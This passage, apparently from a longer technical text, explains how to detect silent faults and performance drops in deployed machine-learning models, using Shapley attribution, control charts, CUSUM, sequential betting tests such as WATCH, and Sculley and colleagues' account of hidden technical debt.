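The method needs outcomes from live use, some overlap between old and new inputs, and a measure that is an average over cases. Its standard errors in the census tests were mostly between half a point and a point, so it is suited to explaining large drops. A fault that lowers performance by a tenth of a point would be too small to distinguish from noise.

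Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the change more finely. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and treat each variable's dependence on its direct causes as a separate mechanism. For any set *C* of mechanisms, they estimate the loss that would result if only those mechanisms switched to their live versions. Val(*C*) is the change in loss from that switch. The effect of switching one mechanism can depend on which others have already switched, so they average over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. For mechanism *d* out of *k*, it is

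$$\text{Attr}(d) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{C \,\not\ni\, d} \binom{k-1}{|C|}^{-1}\big[\text{Val}(C\cup\{d\})-\text{Val}(C)\big]$$

In the example with routine and complex cases, changing only the mix adds 0.06 to the average loss, changing only the relation adds 0.02, and changing both adds 0.11. The mix adds 0.06 if it changes first and 0.09 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 0.075. The relation's share is the remaining 0.035. These figures are close to those from Cai and colleagues' formula but differ from them because there is no single correct way to divide the extra 0.03 that appears only when both change.

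In their main medical test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to four in the South, with only 250 Southern patients to learn from. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they retrained the model with additional older Midwestern patients, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

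The method assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, that the data include every variable in it, and that every value in the live data also occurs in training. The graph matters because different causes can raise the loss by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example with two variables, in which either the inputs drive the outcome or the outcome drives the inputs. A shift in whichever variable is the cause raises the loss by the same amount in both cases, and in general an analyst can't determine the direction from the data alone.

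Later methods address narrower problems. *TRACE* (2026) deals with model updates, and divides the change in loss between the old and new models into generalisation gaps, changed inputs and the change in the model itself. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) is for models that score credit risk. It tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains a decline, then whether shifted inputs do, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model. A pipeline bug that neither test picked up would be misattributed to model degradation.

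*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost too much accuracy, and then which inputs could explain the loss. The researchers applied it to a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1%. The test flagged the number of emergency visits both because its values had shifted and because its relation to the outcome had changed. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, the shift in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Part of the apparent difference between the two groups of patients had come from the hospitals' software.

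### When a bug and a real change leave the same records

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. One month, recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case those users are no more likely to cancel than before. The inputs can look the same either way. Cancellations would eventually show which explanation was right, but in the study's data they took 37 days to become known.

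Sometimes even the outcomes aren't enough to identify a bug. Suppose the software swaps the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. If the labels were right but the hospital had swapped all the surgeons, equipment and patients between the two rooms over a weekend, the database would contain the same rows, with the same durations. No statistic computed from those rows can tell the two cases apart, however many rows there are.

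The team needs evidence from outside the data, such as a record of software changes or a phone call to the operating theatre. Many teams already have some of this evidence. One participant in the 2025 focus groups said their team tracked configuration versions but didn't automatically match them to sudden changes in the data.

A wrong diagnosis can hide the bug. If the team mistakes swapped labels for a real change in the data and retrains, the model learns the swapped labels and the loss recovers. The loss rises again when someone corrects the labels.

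The 2026 study measured how a wrong guess about the cause affects estimates of performance when outcomes haven't arrived yet. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged users who really leave with the share of leavers the model flags. One standard method, which assumes that the population has changed, had an average error of 0.01 when that was true. When the cause was a failed match, its average error was 0.16, while assuming no change in performance would have been off by only 0.09. A method that assumes a recording problem had an error of 0.05 for the failed match and 0.41 for the real change.

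Leest and colleagues propose recording what the pipeline does, such as whether each match succeeded. They then reproduce the known pipeline problems and the change in population on older cases with known outcomes. With missing-value faults in twelve public datasets, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, compared with 4.8 when assuming no change. On a set of loan data, assuming no change did slightly better. The researchers inserted the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified which ones were present, which a real team could rarely do.

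They also ran a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service with five inserted faults. Their method missed a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8. The drop was already in the data before they inserted the faults. It came as the cancellation rate nearly doubled from one week to the next, for reasons they did not establish.

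## Can better statistics on the same average solve the problem?

A team could keep its loss chart and improve the rule that decides when to raise an alarm. Suppose it tests every day, at the 5% level, whether the average loss differs from its normal value. On a healthy system, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no alarm in 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the team has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm a month.

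The team can bring that chance down to 5% by requiring a difference of 3.14 standard errors instead of 1.96. But a stricter threshold delays true alarms. If a fault raises the daily average by one standard error, the first alarm comes after about 6 days on average with the looser threshold and about 62 with the stricter one.

### Control charts

Factories had this problem long before machine learning. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and usually raises an alarm when a point is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. On a chart of daily average loss, the relevant standard deviation is the standard error of one day's average. If a fault shifts the average by *d* standard errors, the mean number of days until an alarm is

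$$\frac{1}{1-[\Phi(3-d)-\Phi(-3-d)]}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses this formula to compare charts.

With no fault, the chart raises an alarm every 370 days on average. In the earlier example with 10,000 predictions a day, the fault shifted the average by a quarter of a standard error, for which the formula gives an alarm every 281 days. An alarm on any given day is therefore only 1.3 times as likely with the fault as without it. A team that put the probability of a fault at 50% before the alarm should raise it to 57% afterwards.

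### Adding up small deviations

The three-sigma rule judges each day separately, so a month of slightly high averages counts for nothing. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here *x_t* is the average loss on day *t*, μ is its normal value, and *k* is an allowance, usually half the shift that the team wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. On a healthy system, the sum falls by *k* a day on average and keeps returning to zero. After a shift of 2*k*, it rises by *k* a day on average. The total rise grows in proportion to the number of days, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so a lasting shift eventually outweighs the variation. A second sum can track falls in the average loss in the same way.

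The textbook chapter illustrates this with 15 simulated measurements whose standard deviation is 5. After the seventh, the mean rises from 50 to about 56.5. No measurement falls outside the three-sigma limits, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth.

The chapter also reports the average number of measurements until an alarm. The exponentially weighted average in the last column is a compromise that gives older measurements less and less weight.

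| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | Weighted average (newest point counts 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A CUSUM can also be tuned to the quarter-sigma fault. With *k* at an eighth of a standard error and a false alarm every 370 days, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 75 days, compared with 281 for the three-sigma chart. In 75 days, the fault spoils about 3,750 predictions. The modest day effect from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.01, raises the delay to about 160 days even if the effects are independent between days.

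CUSUM charts are much less useful for small faults that don't last. With the settings in the table, a fault that raises the average by one standard error for three days adds only about 1.5 to the sum, which must reach 5 to trigger an alarm. Once the fault ends, the sum drifts back down. The three-sigma chart detects large, sudden shifts slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

Teams can also start the sum at *h*/2 instead of zero when a fault is more likely than usual, such as just after a release. In the chapter's calculations, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, but raises the false alarm rate from one every 465 measurements to one every 430.

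### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms occur, but it will raise one if it runs long enough. Some teams want to limit the chance of *ever* raising one, for instance because an alarm means taking the model out of service. Ordinary confidence intervals can't give this guarantee because they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains.

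The error from repeated checking can be large. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) covers how to certify that a model update affects at most 2% of the cases it was meant to leave alone. In a simulation of updates exactly at that limit, recomputing an ordinary 5% bound after every five samples wrongly certified the update 33% of the time. Two methods designed for repeated checking did so 0.05% and 3.3% of the time.

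Such methods can be understood as gambling. Suppose a healthy model is wrong in 10% of cases. A gambler who suspects that it has got worse starts with $1 and bets on every case, doubling the money if the model is wrong and keeping eight-ninths of it if the model is right. If the model is still healthy, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to at most 5%, however long the game lasts. A team that raises an alarm at $20 can therefore check after every case and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

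The guarantee about false alarms does not reduce the dilution. If the error rate doubles to 20% across all cases, the gambler reaches $20 after roughly 67 cases. But if it doubles for only 0.5% of cases, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.05%, and even a gambler who knew the new rate and bet optimally would need about 2.2 million cases.

### Tracking the loss of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used this theory to test whether a model's expected loss has risen by more than a tolerance ε that the team chooses. Neither the original nor the live expected loss is known exactly, so they compare two bounds. A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper bound *U* on the original loss. The live outcomes give a lower bound *L_t*, which the software updates as they arrive. It raises an alarm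 when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

The live bounds form a confidence sequence, meaning they all hold at once with a stated probability. In the betting version, *L_t* is roughly the lowest average loss that a gambler betting against it has not yet won enough to rule out. If the loss has not risen beyond the tolerance, a false alarm requires one of the two bounds to be wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The method needs a loss with a fixed maximum and true outcomes, which may arrive late.

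A simulation tested the effect of repeated checking by recomputing an ordinary bound, with a 10% limit on false alarms, as a stream of yes-or-no outcomes arrived. Its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%, while the betting-based bound stayed within the limit. The usual correction, dividing the 10% among all the checks, gave a weaker test than betting.

They then tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. For handwritten digits, they set a tolerance of 10 percentage points and tried several corruptions, including blurring the digit, drawing a zigzag over it, and moving it. Only moving the digit consistently raised an alarm, although to a person it looks like the least serious of them. For small colour photographs, they added three levels of fog and monitored how often the model's list of candidate labels included the right one. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the thickest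 fog consistently raised an alarm. The method's designers intended it to ignore milder changes.

In a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, *U* was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on live error had to rise about 7.5 points above that rate to trigger an alarm. The 2.5-point margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.15 points, the size of the rise in the earlier example, would take about 280,000 labelled cases.

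When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average expected loss since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to late faults. Suppose a model has handled 10,000 healthy cases when a fault raises its error rate by 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running average doesn't cross the limit until another 10,000 cases later. To catch late faults sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. Like a CUSUM, this version guarantees only a long average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another method for detecting late changes, but the method's expected delay still grows as the rise in loss gets smaller.

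### WATCH

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on the rank of each error instead of the average. For each new case, the software computes *p*, the share of reference cases with larger errors. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of low values suggests that the errors have grown. One of the bets multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − *p*, so an error larger than 90% of the reference errors multiplies it by 1.4, and one larger than only 10% multiplies it by 0.6.

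Ranks can also change for harmless reasons, such as a hospital seeing more young patients, whose outcomes are easier to predict. WATCH adjusts for this by giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the current ones. A second test examines only the inputs. If both tests raise alarms, the researchers conclude that the inputs have changed too much for the adjustment to work. If only the main test raises one, they conclude that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

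They compared detection delays on three datasets after changing that relation. The delays below are average numbers of cases over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | WATCH, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
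| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster under the stricter guarantee, but it lost most of that advantage on two of the three datasets when both methods were allowed occasional false alarms. Betting on ranks without adjusting for inputs was about as fast as WATCH, so the adjustment mainly prevents unnecessary alarms.

The comparison also mixes two aims. Betting on ranks detects a changed pattern of errors, while Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the average has risen beyond a tolerance. They had already criticised unadjusted rank-based tests for not targeting such a rise. In their simulations, these tests behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift, and usually caught only sharp changes. WATCH handles some harmless changes better, but it still has no setting for how much extra loss the team will accept.

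Its false-alarm guarantee also needed a correction. Earlier versions of the paper left out the necessary condition that new cases not depend on the order of past ones. The researchers found the gap with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 5. They report that the condition holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results stand.

### Monitoring with few outcomes or none

All these tests need true outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a second model's predictions of how large the first model's errors would be. The predictions were poor, but they often separated large errors from small ones. The researchers therefore tracked the share of predicted errors above a threshold, rather than their average, and raised an alarm when that share rose too far.

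Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, this counting method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% false alarms. The researchers scored each method against the same kind of test run on the true errors, so the two methods had different lists of harmful shifts to catch. On US census data from other states and years, counting caught only 48% of harmful shifts, though averaging caught just 1%.

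Counting large errors can also help when true outcomes are available. Suppose a fault moves 0.5% of cases into the range that previously held the worst 1% of losses. A team comparing two windows would need about 8,000 cases in each to detect the extra large losses with 80% power. If losses follow a normal distribution, the team would need about 90,000 in each to detect the fault by comparing average losses. But if the fault raises each affected loss only slightly, few cases cross the threshold, and counting does worse than averaging.

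Without outcomes, the false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that the second model won't wrongly flag a larger share of cases in live use than it did before. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, though they found only small violations in realistic tests. The second model may also miss pipeline faults, because it learned from errors made while the pipeline worked. If the software gives both models the wrong operating room, nothing in the second model's training would lead it to predict a larger error.

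A small number of true outcomes can correct such estimates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label most cases and people to label a few. In its simplest form, their estimate of the loss is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{\ell}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\tilde{\ell}_i)$$

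where ℓ̃ is the loss according to the labelling model and ℓ is the true loss. The first term covers the *N* cases without true labels, and the second uses the *n* cases with them to correct the labelling model's bias. If that model finds a 12% error rate on the large set, but finds 11% on a small set where the true rate is 15%, the estimate is 12 + 4 = 16%.

In the image test, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The average loss crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method using no true labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the loss crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone did so at about step 530. A stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm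 forward to about step 450. In a separate check without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. Most of the other tests allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many teams would find too high.

Researchers have extended sequential tests beyond average loss. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, cites versions that monitor fairness and whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Practice may take longer to change, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* sets out the theory of continuous monitoring but uses simple thresholds in its own evaluation.

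### What the tolerance hides

Suppose a team runs Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% limit on false alarms. An alarm is good evidence that average accuracy since deployment has fallen by more than 5 points, but it doesn't show whether the model has become slightly worse for everyone or useless for one hospital in fifteen. WATCH can suggest whether the inputs or their relation to outcomes changed, but it couldn't distinguish the swapped room labels from a real exchange of rooms.

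If a fault makes every prediction wrong for 4% of cases, accuracy can fall by at most 4 points. If the test tolerates a drop of that size, it is working correctly when it never raises an alarm, even after a billion cases. Setting the tolerance to zero would let the test detect such faults, but with enough data it would also detect every lasting harmless rise in loss, including the ordinary gap between held-out and next-day loss. To avoid those alarms, the team has to set the tolerance above the changes it considers normal, and the test then misses any fault that moves the average by less than the tolerance.

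## What is hidden technical debt, and how does it produce silent faults?

Even good tests of the average loss miss faults that affect few cases, so it matters how easily such faults arise. Engineers at Google have argued that machine-learning systems are especially prone to them because of how teams build and maintain those systems. They call the underlying problem hidden technical debt.

### Cunningham's metaphor

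The comparison with debt comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a programmer's report on building software for managing short-term investments. Cunningham compared releasing the first version of a program to taking out a loan. The company gets a working product sooner and repays the loan by rewriting the code. Until then, the interest is the time programmers spend on code that isn't quite right. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if programmers repaid it promptly, but warned that unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

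In the workshop paper *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014), Sculley, Davydov and colleagues applied the idea of technical debt to systems that learn from data. Sculley, Holt and colleagues set out the argument at greater length in the better-known *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argue that these systems have all the debt of ordinary code, plus system-level debt in the connections between data, models and other programs. Tidying the code and testing its parts don't remove this system-level debt.

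Programmers' usual tools don't detect it either. A compiler can often report that someone has deleted a function the program needs before anyone runs the program, but there is usually no equivalent tool to report that someone has stopped filling a database column a model needs.

Hidden technical debt can remain in a system for years without making any prediction worse, until a later change, often a sensible one, turns it into a fault.

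### Inputs that change under the model

A model combines its inputs, so the weight it gives each one depends on all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also apply the rule to training settings and the choice of data.

Suppose a model estimates how long an operation will take, giving 90% weight to the surgeon's past cases and 10% to the hospital's standard times. The standard time for one procedure is 30 minutes too long, but this adds only 3 minutes to the estimate, and nobody notices. Then the records of past cases become less complete, and the next retraining shifts the weights to 40% and 60%. The old error now adds 18 minutes. No error message appears because every value still has a valid format. An engineer who looks for recent changes to the standard times won't find any.

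One possible remedy is to train separate models and average their predictions, but the models can become entangled. If two models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 7.1 minutes. Suppose a team then reduces one model's standard deviation to 9 minutes, but in a way that gives its errors a correlation of 0.5 with the other model's. The standard deviation of the average's error rises to 8.2 minutes. The team sees its own model's loss fall, even though the system as a whole has got worse.

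Many inputs also come from systems that other teams run. These inputs can change whenever the other team edits its code or, if they are the output of another model, when someone retrains that model. Sculley and colleagues call these unstable data dependencies and point out that even improving an input can do harm. In their example, an input was wrong when the model learned from it, so the model has probably fitted itself to the wrong values, and a silent correction suddenly disrupts its predictions.

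A delivery company, for instance, might predict arrival times using a mapping service that underestimates travel times in one city by 10 minutes. During training, the delivery model learns to add 10 minutes there. When the mapping team fixes the error, the model keeps adding 10 minutes, so all its predicted arrival times for the city are 10 minutes too late. Checks on the input are unlikely to catch this, because the new travel times are more accurate than the old ones.

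If the model's errors previously averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the mean squared error in that city rises from 400 to 500. If the city has 2% of the deliveries, the overall mean squared error rises from 400 to 402.

The company could have kept a frozen copy of the old travel times and switched to the new ones only after testing them. This prevents the surprise, but the copy goes out of date, and someone has to maintain several versions of the same data.

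### The product-number example

Sculley and colleagues' clearest example of a hidden debt involves an input that the model barely needs. It unfolds in four steps:

1. A company replaces its old product numbers with new ones. To ease the transition, engineers leave both in the system as features.
2. New products get only a new number. Old products may have both, and the model continues to rely on the old number for some of them.
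3. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers.
4. The model receives a blank where it used to receive a number.

They don't explain what happens next, except to say that it won't be a good day for the system's maintainers. In many pipelines, a program would replace the blank with a default value. The model would then treat a familiar product as if the training data contained little about it, and return a plausible but worse prediction. New products would be unaffected, since they never had an old number.

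*Machine Learning* (2016), a blog post that quotes the workshop paper at length, gives a fuller version of the story. The two schemes come from a merger of teams, and the person who deletes the code is trying to clean it up. Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken what used to work, miss the problem because no one else still uses the old numbers.

If the model relied on the old numbers for 2% of its predictions, and the loss on those predictions rises by 0.1, the average loss rises by only 0.002. In the earlier service with 10,000 predictions a day, the team would need 141 days of data after the deletion for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

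The company hardly needed the old numbers, because a model trained without them could have learned the same things from the new ones. But the deployed model still relied on the old ones. A team can avoid this fault by removing the feature, retraining and deploying the new model before it stops filling the column. If it empties the column first, the fault lasts until it retrains, and perhaps longer. If the team trains on a year of history, then a month after the deletion about eleven-twelfths of the training data still contain old numbers, so the new model may learn to rely on them again.

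Inputs like this build up in several ways. Some were useful until newer features made them redundant. Others were added in a bundle that a team, under deadline pressure, tested only as a whole. Researchers also add features for tiny gains in accuracy. And when two features are correlated, a training method may produce a model that relies on the one that doesn't cause the outcome, so its predictions may get worse if the correlation ends.

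Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out each feature in turn and measuring how much accuracy drops. They also describe a tool at Google that lets engineers label data sources and features, then automatically checks that every dependency has the required labels. According to the extracts in *Machine Learning*, the tool let one team safely delete thousands of lines of feature-related code per quarter, and often prevented new models from using broken or outdated features. Teams can therefore track their data, but someone has to build the tools and keep the labels up to date.

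### Other systems that use the predictions

A model can also cause problems in other systems. Its predictions often end up in log files or shared databases, where engineers on other teams use them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call systems that use predictions this way undeclared consumers.

Suppose the hospital's scheduling team changes its model to include the 25 minutes of cleaning after each operation, and updates the scheduling software to match. A staffing program that reads the predictions from a log already adds 25 minutes for cleaning, so it now counts the cleaning twice. The scheduling team compares its predictions with the new, longer times and sees no rise in loss. The damage appears only in the staffing rota, which that team doesn't monitor. With access controls, the team would at least have known who was using its predictions.

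Correction cascades create the same risk, but here the team builds the dependency deliberately. To adapt an existing model to a slightly different problem, the team trains a second model to make small corrections to the first. If the first model's estimates are 20 minutes too short at a new hospital, the second learns to add 20. When someone later fixes the first model, the second still adds 20, and the estimates become 20 minutes too long. With several layers of correction, improving any one model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding features that let the first model distinguish the two problems, or training a separate model for the new one.

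In a feedback loop, a model affects the data it later learns from. A shop's recommendation model may rank a good product so low that nobody sees it. No one clicks on it, so the training data contain nothing that would correct the mistake. The average loss covers only the products users saw, and the model may be accurate on those. Some algorithms try out options to learn about them, but Sculley and colleagues warn that these algorithms may not work with the huge number of options in real systems. Showing some items at random reduces the problem, just as exempting some messages from a spam filter does.

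Feedback loops that run through two systems are harder to find. The workshop paper, as quoted in *Machine Learning*, describes a model that predicts how often readers will click on a news headline. A separate program begins using those predictions to set the headline's font size. Larger headlines attract more clicks, which raise the predictions, which make the headlines larger. The predictions may stay accurate because readers do click more on larger headlines, so the loss could stay low while the headlines grew absurdly large. The two systems can also belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues point out that a bug in one firm's stock-market model could change its trades, and therefore the prices that another firm's model learns from.

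### The code and settings around the model

Only a small part of a machine-learning system does any learning. Sculley and colleagues suggest, without saying they measured it, that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose software packages. Glue code often depends on the quirks of one package, such as how it represents a missing value. If an update changed that, the glue code could pass on missing values as zeros, which might not trigger an error because zero is a valid number.

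Data preparation can turn into what Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle, as engineers add sources, joins and sampling steps one at a time, often with intermediate files in between. If a step that joins two tables finds fewer matches than before, it still produces a file in the right format, and the next step can't detect that rows are missing. Testing each step separately won't reveal this, and testing the whole pipeline takes a lot of work. Sculley and colleagues think the only way to avoid a jungle is to design data collection and feature extraction as a whole, which may mean starting again.

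Engineers also try out ideas by adding optional branches to the live code. Each branch takes little work to add, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and twenty have more than a million, so nobody can test them all. Years later, a change of settings can reactivate an abandoned branch, and the program will run it like any other code. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently for this reason. The workshop paper also reports that engineers cleaning up one important system at Google could remove tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code.

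A system's configuration specifies which features, dates and training settings it uses. In an actively developed system, the configuration can be longer than the code, yet engineers often treat it as an afterthought. In one of the paper's examples, the system logged a feature incorrectly from 14 to 17 September. Anyone who trains a model has to know this and exclude those dates. If an engineer copies the settings for a new model but leaves out the exclusion, training runs normally. Four days are about 1% of a year's data, so the new model will probably be only slightly worse, and the engineer has no better version to compare it with. Sculley and colleagues want teams to review configuration as carefully as code, and to have tools that make it easy to see how two models' settings differ.

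A fixed threshold can fail because the model improves. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that scores above 0.9, and the old model gave a score of 0.92 to a group of messages, though only 85% of them were spam. A retrained model correctly gives them 0.85. Its loss falls because its probabilities are more accurate, but the filter now lets the whole group through. The person who chose 0.9 had tuned it to the old model's scores. Sculley and colleagues recommend using software to reset the threshold from held-out data whenever the model changes.

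### The monitoring that Sculley and colleagues propose

Sculley and colleagues argue that tests before release are not enough when the world keeps changing, so teams also need to monitor their systems in real time. They say it isn't always obvious what to monitor, because many of these systems are meant to change their behaviour, but they suggest three starting points.

Prediction bias is a mismatch between what a model predicts and what happens, taken over many cases. If a system is working, the distribution of its predictions should usually equal the distribution of the outcomes. The simplest version compares the two averages:

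$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

Here *ŷᵢ* is the prediction for case *i* and *yᵢ* is the outcome. To compute this, the team needs only the sums of the predictions and of the outcomes for the same cases, whereas the loss requires matching each prediction with its outcome.

It can also be much more sensitive. In the delivery example, predictions became 10 minutes too long for 2% of deliveries, which adds 0.2 minutes to the overall bias. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 157,000 deliveries per window for an 80% chance of an alarm. Detecting the same fault from the squared error takes about 1.25 million, because squaring discards the direction of each error and this fault shifts predictions in one direction.

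But a useless model can pass the test. Suppose a tenth of a website's users click on an advertisement 21% of the time and the rest click 1% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 1% = 3%. A model that ignores its inputs and predicts 3% for everyone has zero bias, because its average prediction equals the average outcome. Sculley and colleagues point out this weakness and call such a model a null model. A fault that blanked out every input could turn a good model into something close to a null model, and the overall bias might not change.

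"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommends computing the bias separately for different slices of the data. The null model predicts 3% for everyone, so its bias is 3% − 21% = −18 percentage points for the frequent clickers and 3% − 1% = +2 for everyone else. These cancel in the average because 0.1 × (−18) + 0.9 × 2 = 0. Slicing exposes the fault only if the bias differs between slices. If the team split users by odd and even account numbers, the null model would pass in both halves.

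Slicing would also help with the other examples. If the delivery company looked at the affected city alone, it would need only about 63 deliveries in each window. And if the swap made predictions 15 minutes too long in one operating room and 15 minutes too short in the other, with equal numbers of operations, the overall bias would be zero, but the bias in each room would be obvious.

Action limits restrict what a system may do, such as how many messages it can mark as spam or how much it can bid. When the system reaches a limit, software alerts a person. Sculley and colleagues advise setting the limits wide enough to avoid false alarms, so they catch only large failures. If a filter normally blocks 2% of messages and the limit is 5%, a fault that wrongly blocks another 0.5% won't trigger an alert.

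The third proposal is to monitor the upstream processes that supply the model's data. The owners of these processes should test them against a standard that takes the model's needs into account, and any alert should also reach the team that runs the model. This would catch a feed that broke by accident. It might not catch the missing product numbers, because someone stopped filling them deliberately and the process was working as its owners intended. To catch that fault, someone would have had to record that the model still used the numbers.

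Sculley and colleagues consider it risky to wait for a person to respond to these alerts when a problem is urgent. They think it is often worth building systems that can respond automatically.

### How strong is the evidence?

The 2015 paper reports the experience of engineers who ran large systems at Google. It doesn't count faults, compare systems with more and less debt, or measure the debt's effects. It uses the product numbers and the corrected input as illustrations and doesn't say whether either happened. The arithmetic above shows that these mechanisms can produce silent faults, but not how often they do.

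Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict metric to track over time, and that a team's speed isn't evidence of low debt because the full effects appear only later. This is sensible advice, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a team with no visible problems might have little debt or might not have felt its effects yet. Instead of a metric, they suggest questions such as how precisely a team can measure the effect of a change, and whether improving one model makes others worse.

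Programmers often leave comments, such as "TODO" or "FIXME", admitting that their code needs more work. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) examined whether the debts that Sculley and colleagues described are common in real projects. They used software to search the comments in 318 open-source machine-learning projects and 318 other projects. It classified 1.87% of the comments in the first group as admissions of debt, and 0.93% in the second. The debt was more common in code that prepares data and builds models than in code that validates or deploys them.

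OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, collected 68,820 such comments from the history of 2,641 machine-learning projects and classified a sample of 856 by hand. They took some of their categories, including glue code, directly from the Google papers. Of the 556 labels for debts specific to machine learning, 31% concerned dependence on data, more than any other group, and 17% concerned gaps in the programmers' understanding. Only about 27% of the 68,820 comments had disappeared from the code by January 2021.

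Tang, Khatchadourian and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical study of refactorings and technical debt in Machine Learning systems*, found that programmers restructuring their code most often reworked configuration and model code. Tang and colleagues also proposed seven new categories of debt. The categories that OBrien and colleagues adopted include duplicated model code and duplicated code for computing features. Duplicated feature code is a likely source of training-serving skew, because someone can change one copy and forget the other.

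These studies support the claim that machine-learning code accumulates debt around data and configuration. Their evidence about silent faults is much weaker, because none of the three counts wrong predictions and a comment records only debt that at least one programmer knew about. The person who deleted the old product numbers would have had no reason to write one. Bhatia and colleagues also leave out debt in data and in trained models, where much of the hidden debt would be. A high rate of comments could be a good sign if it means programmers are more willing to write down problems.

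### Debt in systems built around language models

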